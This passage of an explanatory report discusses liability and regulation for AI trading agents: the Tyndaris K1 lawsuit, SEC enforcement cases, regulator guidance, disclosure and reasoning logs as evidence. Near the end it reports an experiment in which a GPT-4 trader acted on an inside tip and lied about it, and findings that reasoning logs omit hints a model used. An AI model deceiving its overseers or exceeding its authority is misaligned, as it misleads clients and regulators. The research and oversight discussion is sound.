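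### Why did the Claude portfolio's account close?

Alejandro Lopez-Lira never explained why the Claude portfolio's account on X closed in August 2026, and the published reasons are conjecture. One is that Anthropic may have objected to the use of Claude's name. Ber suggested in Globes that questions of responsibility deter social networks and AI companies, since investors who lose money may blame them.

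Neither explanation fits all the facts. Fear of complaints from investors would apply equally to Lopez-Lira's DeepSeek portfolio, but another of his X accounts kept promoting it. An objection by Anthropic to the use of Claude's name would explain why the two portfolios were treated differently, but the Claude portfolio kept its name and its followers on Autopilot.

It remains unknown who closed the account, whether any company or regulator had complained, and whether the closure was related to investor protection. Nothing published suggests that a regulator was involved. Published accounts also still disagree about whether Claude or Lopez-Lira's team had the final say over the shares, which would matter more to a follower who wanted to make a claim.

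### The tycoon and the supercomputer

The best-known lawsuit over an AI's trading losses predates today's chatbots. *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, describes how the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan met Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris in March 2017. Costa was offering an account run by K1, a computer system that analyzed news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predicted the price of US stock futures. Li liked the idea of a fully automated manager and let K1 manage $2.5 billion, made up of $250 million of his own money and the rest borrowed from Citigroup.

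Trading began in late 2017. On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures. US inflation figures then came out higher than expected and the index fell. When the loss reached 1.4%, a stop-loss (a preset instruction to sell) closed the position at a loss of $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. The account's loss was about 8% of Li's own money, because he had borrowed nine dollars for every dollar he put in.

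Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on the two sides' written arguments, puts the total losses at about $22 million. Li's company, VWM, demanded that the trading stop. Tyndaris sued VWM in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

The two sides disagreed about three main points:

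- **Testing.** Costa had shown Li simulations with double-digit returns, and Tyndaris stated that it had tested K1 extensively on past data and in live markets. Li disputed how thorough the tests were.
- **The stop-loss.** Li said he had been told that K1 would work out a suitable level every day from market conditions, and his lawyers called the 1.4% limit "crude and inappropriate". Costa said he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx built K1, told Bloomberg that it wasn't designed to set stop-losses at all.
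- **Timing.** Li believed K1 would trade at the best moments during the day. In fact it made at most one trade, in the morning. Costa's lawyers said trading on several signals a day was a later ambition.

Simmons & Simmons report that VWM had wanted a fund without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. That made it harder for VWM to complain that nobody had intervened. But Tyndaris still had a duty to manage the account as a prudent professional would, so the court would have had to decide how much human intervention that duty required.

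The parties settled in May 2020, before the court could rule on any of these questions, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025).

The dispute was mainly about what Costa had told a customer, and very little about why K1 expected the index to rise that morning. A court can establish what Costa said from emails and witnesses, even if nobody understands the computer. The lawyer Karishma Paroha asked in Insurance Journal what would happen if no human did the selling, since misrepresentation concerns what a person said. The tribunal in the Air Canada case has since partly answered her question by treating the chatbot's false statement as the airline's own.

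### False claims and known flaws

US regulators have also acted against firms without waiting for investors to sue. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two advisers that had advertised AI they didn't have. Delphia, based in Toronto, falsely claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

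Global Predictions' client contract also included a liability hedge clause, a term meant to excuse an adviser from liability. The SEC found the clause impermissible. Clients can't waive the whole fiduciary duty, which limits an adviser's ability to make them sign away claims over an AI's decisions.

The SEC (2025) found that employees at Two Sigma, a large manager of computer-run investments, had identified weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm hadn't reasonably addressed them. An employee was later able to make unauthorised changes to models (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments*, 2025). Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules.

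According to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, Two Sigma said it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients. The firm neither admitted nor denied the charges. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher with fraud over changes to the firm's models.

The Two Sigma case is the most useful precedent for operators of trading agents. The firm was penalized because people there knew of a serious weakness and left it unfixed for years. Nobody had to prove why a model made any particular trade. Someone who manages clients' money with an agent known to ignore its limits or invent prices would be in a similar position.

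Other recent cases have mostly concerned false claims. *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal* (Ruscoe, 2025) reports on a self-styled hedge fund chief who pleaded guilty to cheating investors with claims about AI-driven high-frequency trading. His $4.1 million settlement with the SEC counts as paid if he pays the restitution in his criminal case. In January 2025 the SEC also settled with Presto, a restaurant technology company that had claimed its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when people were still helping with most of them. No language-model agent made the trades in any of these cases, so regulators have yet to show how they would treat one that did.

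### What regulators expect of firms that use agents

Regulators mostly apply existing rules to AI. Their recent publications explain how a firm might comply, but don't have the force of those rules.

| Regulator | Binding rules | Recent guidance and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| SEC (US advisers and funds) | Fiduciary duty; ban on misleading advertising; order records | Examination priorities for 2026: honest claims about AI and procedures for supervising it |
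| FINRA (US brokers) | Rules on supervision, fair dealing and records | December 2025 report: logs, model versions and human review |
| ESMA (EU) | EU law on suitability and acting in the client's best interests, which national regulators enforce | March 2025 warning to investors about relying on public AI tools |
| FCA (UK) | Consumer Duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers; named senior managers | September 2025 statement that it plans no extra rules for AI |
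| MAS (Singapore) | Advisers need a reasonable basis for recommendations | November 2025 proposal for guidelines on AI risk, including agents |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulatory body, has warned of risks such as AI agents that act without a person's approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports that FINRA suggests firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias.

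That report is guidance, but the duty to supervise is binding. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that FINRA's Rule 3110 on supervision applies when an AI takes action rather than just drafting text. DLA Piper (2025) infers that firms need at least some human oversight or quality testing, and shouldn't "set it and forget it". IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference that firms' obligations don't change because of AI, and that identifiable people must be accountable for what it does.

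The SEC has no special rule for AI either. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but withdrew it in June 2025. Its examiners can still ask how an adviser supervises its AI, but Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight. Misra (2026), in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, recommends human review of AI outputs to address many of these risks. As with AI shopkeepers, this only works if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with the AI.

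FINRA generally requires a senior person at a broker to approve each retail communication before use. In July 2026 it proposed letting firms decide which communications need this approval, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* (2026). Firms would have to consider whether a message recommends an investment or seems tailored to one person. They would also have to provide training and continuing monitoring for communications they no longer approved in advance. The proposal doesn't cover trades, but it would replace some prior approval with monitoring, as many operators of AI agents have done.

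In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on a system that makes a named senior manager responsible for each important part of a firm. Managers can face personal penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This is the most direct form of accountability in the table, since it prevents a board from claiming that nobody is responsible for an AI's mistakes. But in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FCA for waiting too long to act on AI, and asked it to explain by the end of the year what it expects of those managers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) gave more detail in its proposal, asking firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and match the controls to the risk of each.

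### Is it enough to warn the client?

Disclosure is the traditional remedy when a client can't watch the manager at work. But the manager, like the client, may be unable to explain why a model traded. Anthony Todd, co-founder of the investment firm Aspect Capital, told Bloomberg in a 2019 report carried by Insurance Journal that a manager using machine learning might be unable to explain why they hold a position. Marcus Storr, who chooses hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, said his team couldn't judge the code, so it judged the set-up and the research staff.

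Good disclosure could still have prevented much of the Tyndaris dispute. Simmons & Simmons recommend a document that explains the type of model, its data, how the manager tested it and how much human oversight it gets. Such a document would have settled who set the stop-loss and how often K1 traded, since neither question depends on why the model predicted a rise.

It is also unfair to demand a perfect explanation only from machines, since human managers buy shares on instinct and may come up with the reasons afterwards. The law requires managers to act carefully and within the agreed strategy. They can do that with a model they can't fully explain by testing it, limiting its positions and stopping it when it behaves unexpectedly.

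But Marta learns almost nothing about her risk from a warning such as "our model's decisions may be impossible to explain." A promise to sell everything if the account falls by 15% is more useful, though prices can fall past that level before the sale goes through. She can decide whether she could bear such a loss, and the broker's records would later show whether the manager kept the promise. Li had lawyers and $250 million, so he could have negotiated a detailed contract, but the average follower of Lopez-Lira's portfolios has about $3,800 and can only accept the terms or leave.

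Disclosure also can't replace fixing a fault. A Two Sigma client who read that the firm's models had weaknesses couldn't have repaired them. An SEC official quoted in InvestmentNews said, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." Disclosure is therefore enough to make clients accept ordinary market risk, as long as they understand it, but not a manager's neglect.

### Explanations and order records as evidence

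If Marta sued a manager, she would want the order records and the reasoning log. The order records show what the model bought, when, at what price and with how much borrowed money. The reasoning log contains the text the model produced before it traded.

The orders are the more reliable evidence because a broker or exchange keeps its own copy, which neither the model nor its manager can easily rewrite. They can prove that an account broke its limits, traded far too often or held shares the client had excluded, but they can't show whether a person overruled the model or whether the model acted on inside information.

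A reasoning log might show that, but it can be wrong about the model's reasons. The GPT-4 trader in Apollo Research's experiment bought shares on an inside tip and then told its manager that it had followed market trends. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a court shouldn't assume that an innocent explanation is complete.

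Damaging log entries deserve more weight than innocent ones. If a log contains the entry "this merger isn't public yet, but the profit would be large", the model clearly had the tip, and the manager could have found the entry by searching. An innocent entry, such as "technology shares look strong", doesn't prove that the model had no tip.

The best evidence of a model's reasons may come from running the decision again. If the firm kept everything the harness sent to the model, an expert could give the model the same information 100 times with the tip and 100 times without it. If it bought the shares 75 times with the tip and 10 times without, the tip almost certainly influenced its choice, whatever explanation it gave. A single rerun would prove little, because the same model can make different trades from the same information. The test also requires the exact version of the model, which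 its maker may have retired by the time a case reaches court. If the firm had recorded the version, as FINRA suggests, the expert would know which model to use, but the record wouldn't keep that model available.

Firms may not have to keep the records needed for this test. In a passage that DLA Piper quotes, FINRA notes that record-keeping rules can apply when firms use generative AI. But in July 2026, Duane Morris' *Compliance Insights For Broker-Dealers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still listed it as an open question whether the law should require brokers to keep prompts and outputs. A manager has a reason to delete logs that might embarrass it, so clients would be better off with contracts that require the manager to keep them.

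A US adviser registered with the SEC must keep a memorandum of each order it places for a client. The memorandum must name the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed the order. The SEC wrote that rule long before AI agents existed, and a firm whose model both recommended the trade and placed the order has to decide whose name to enter.
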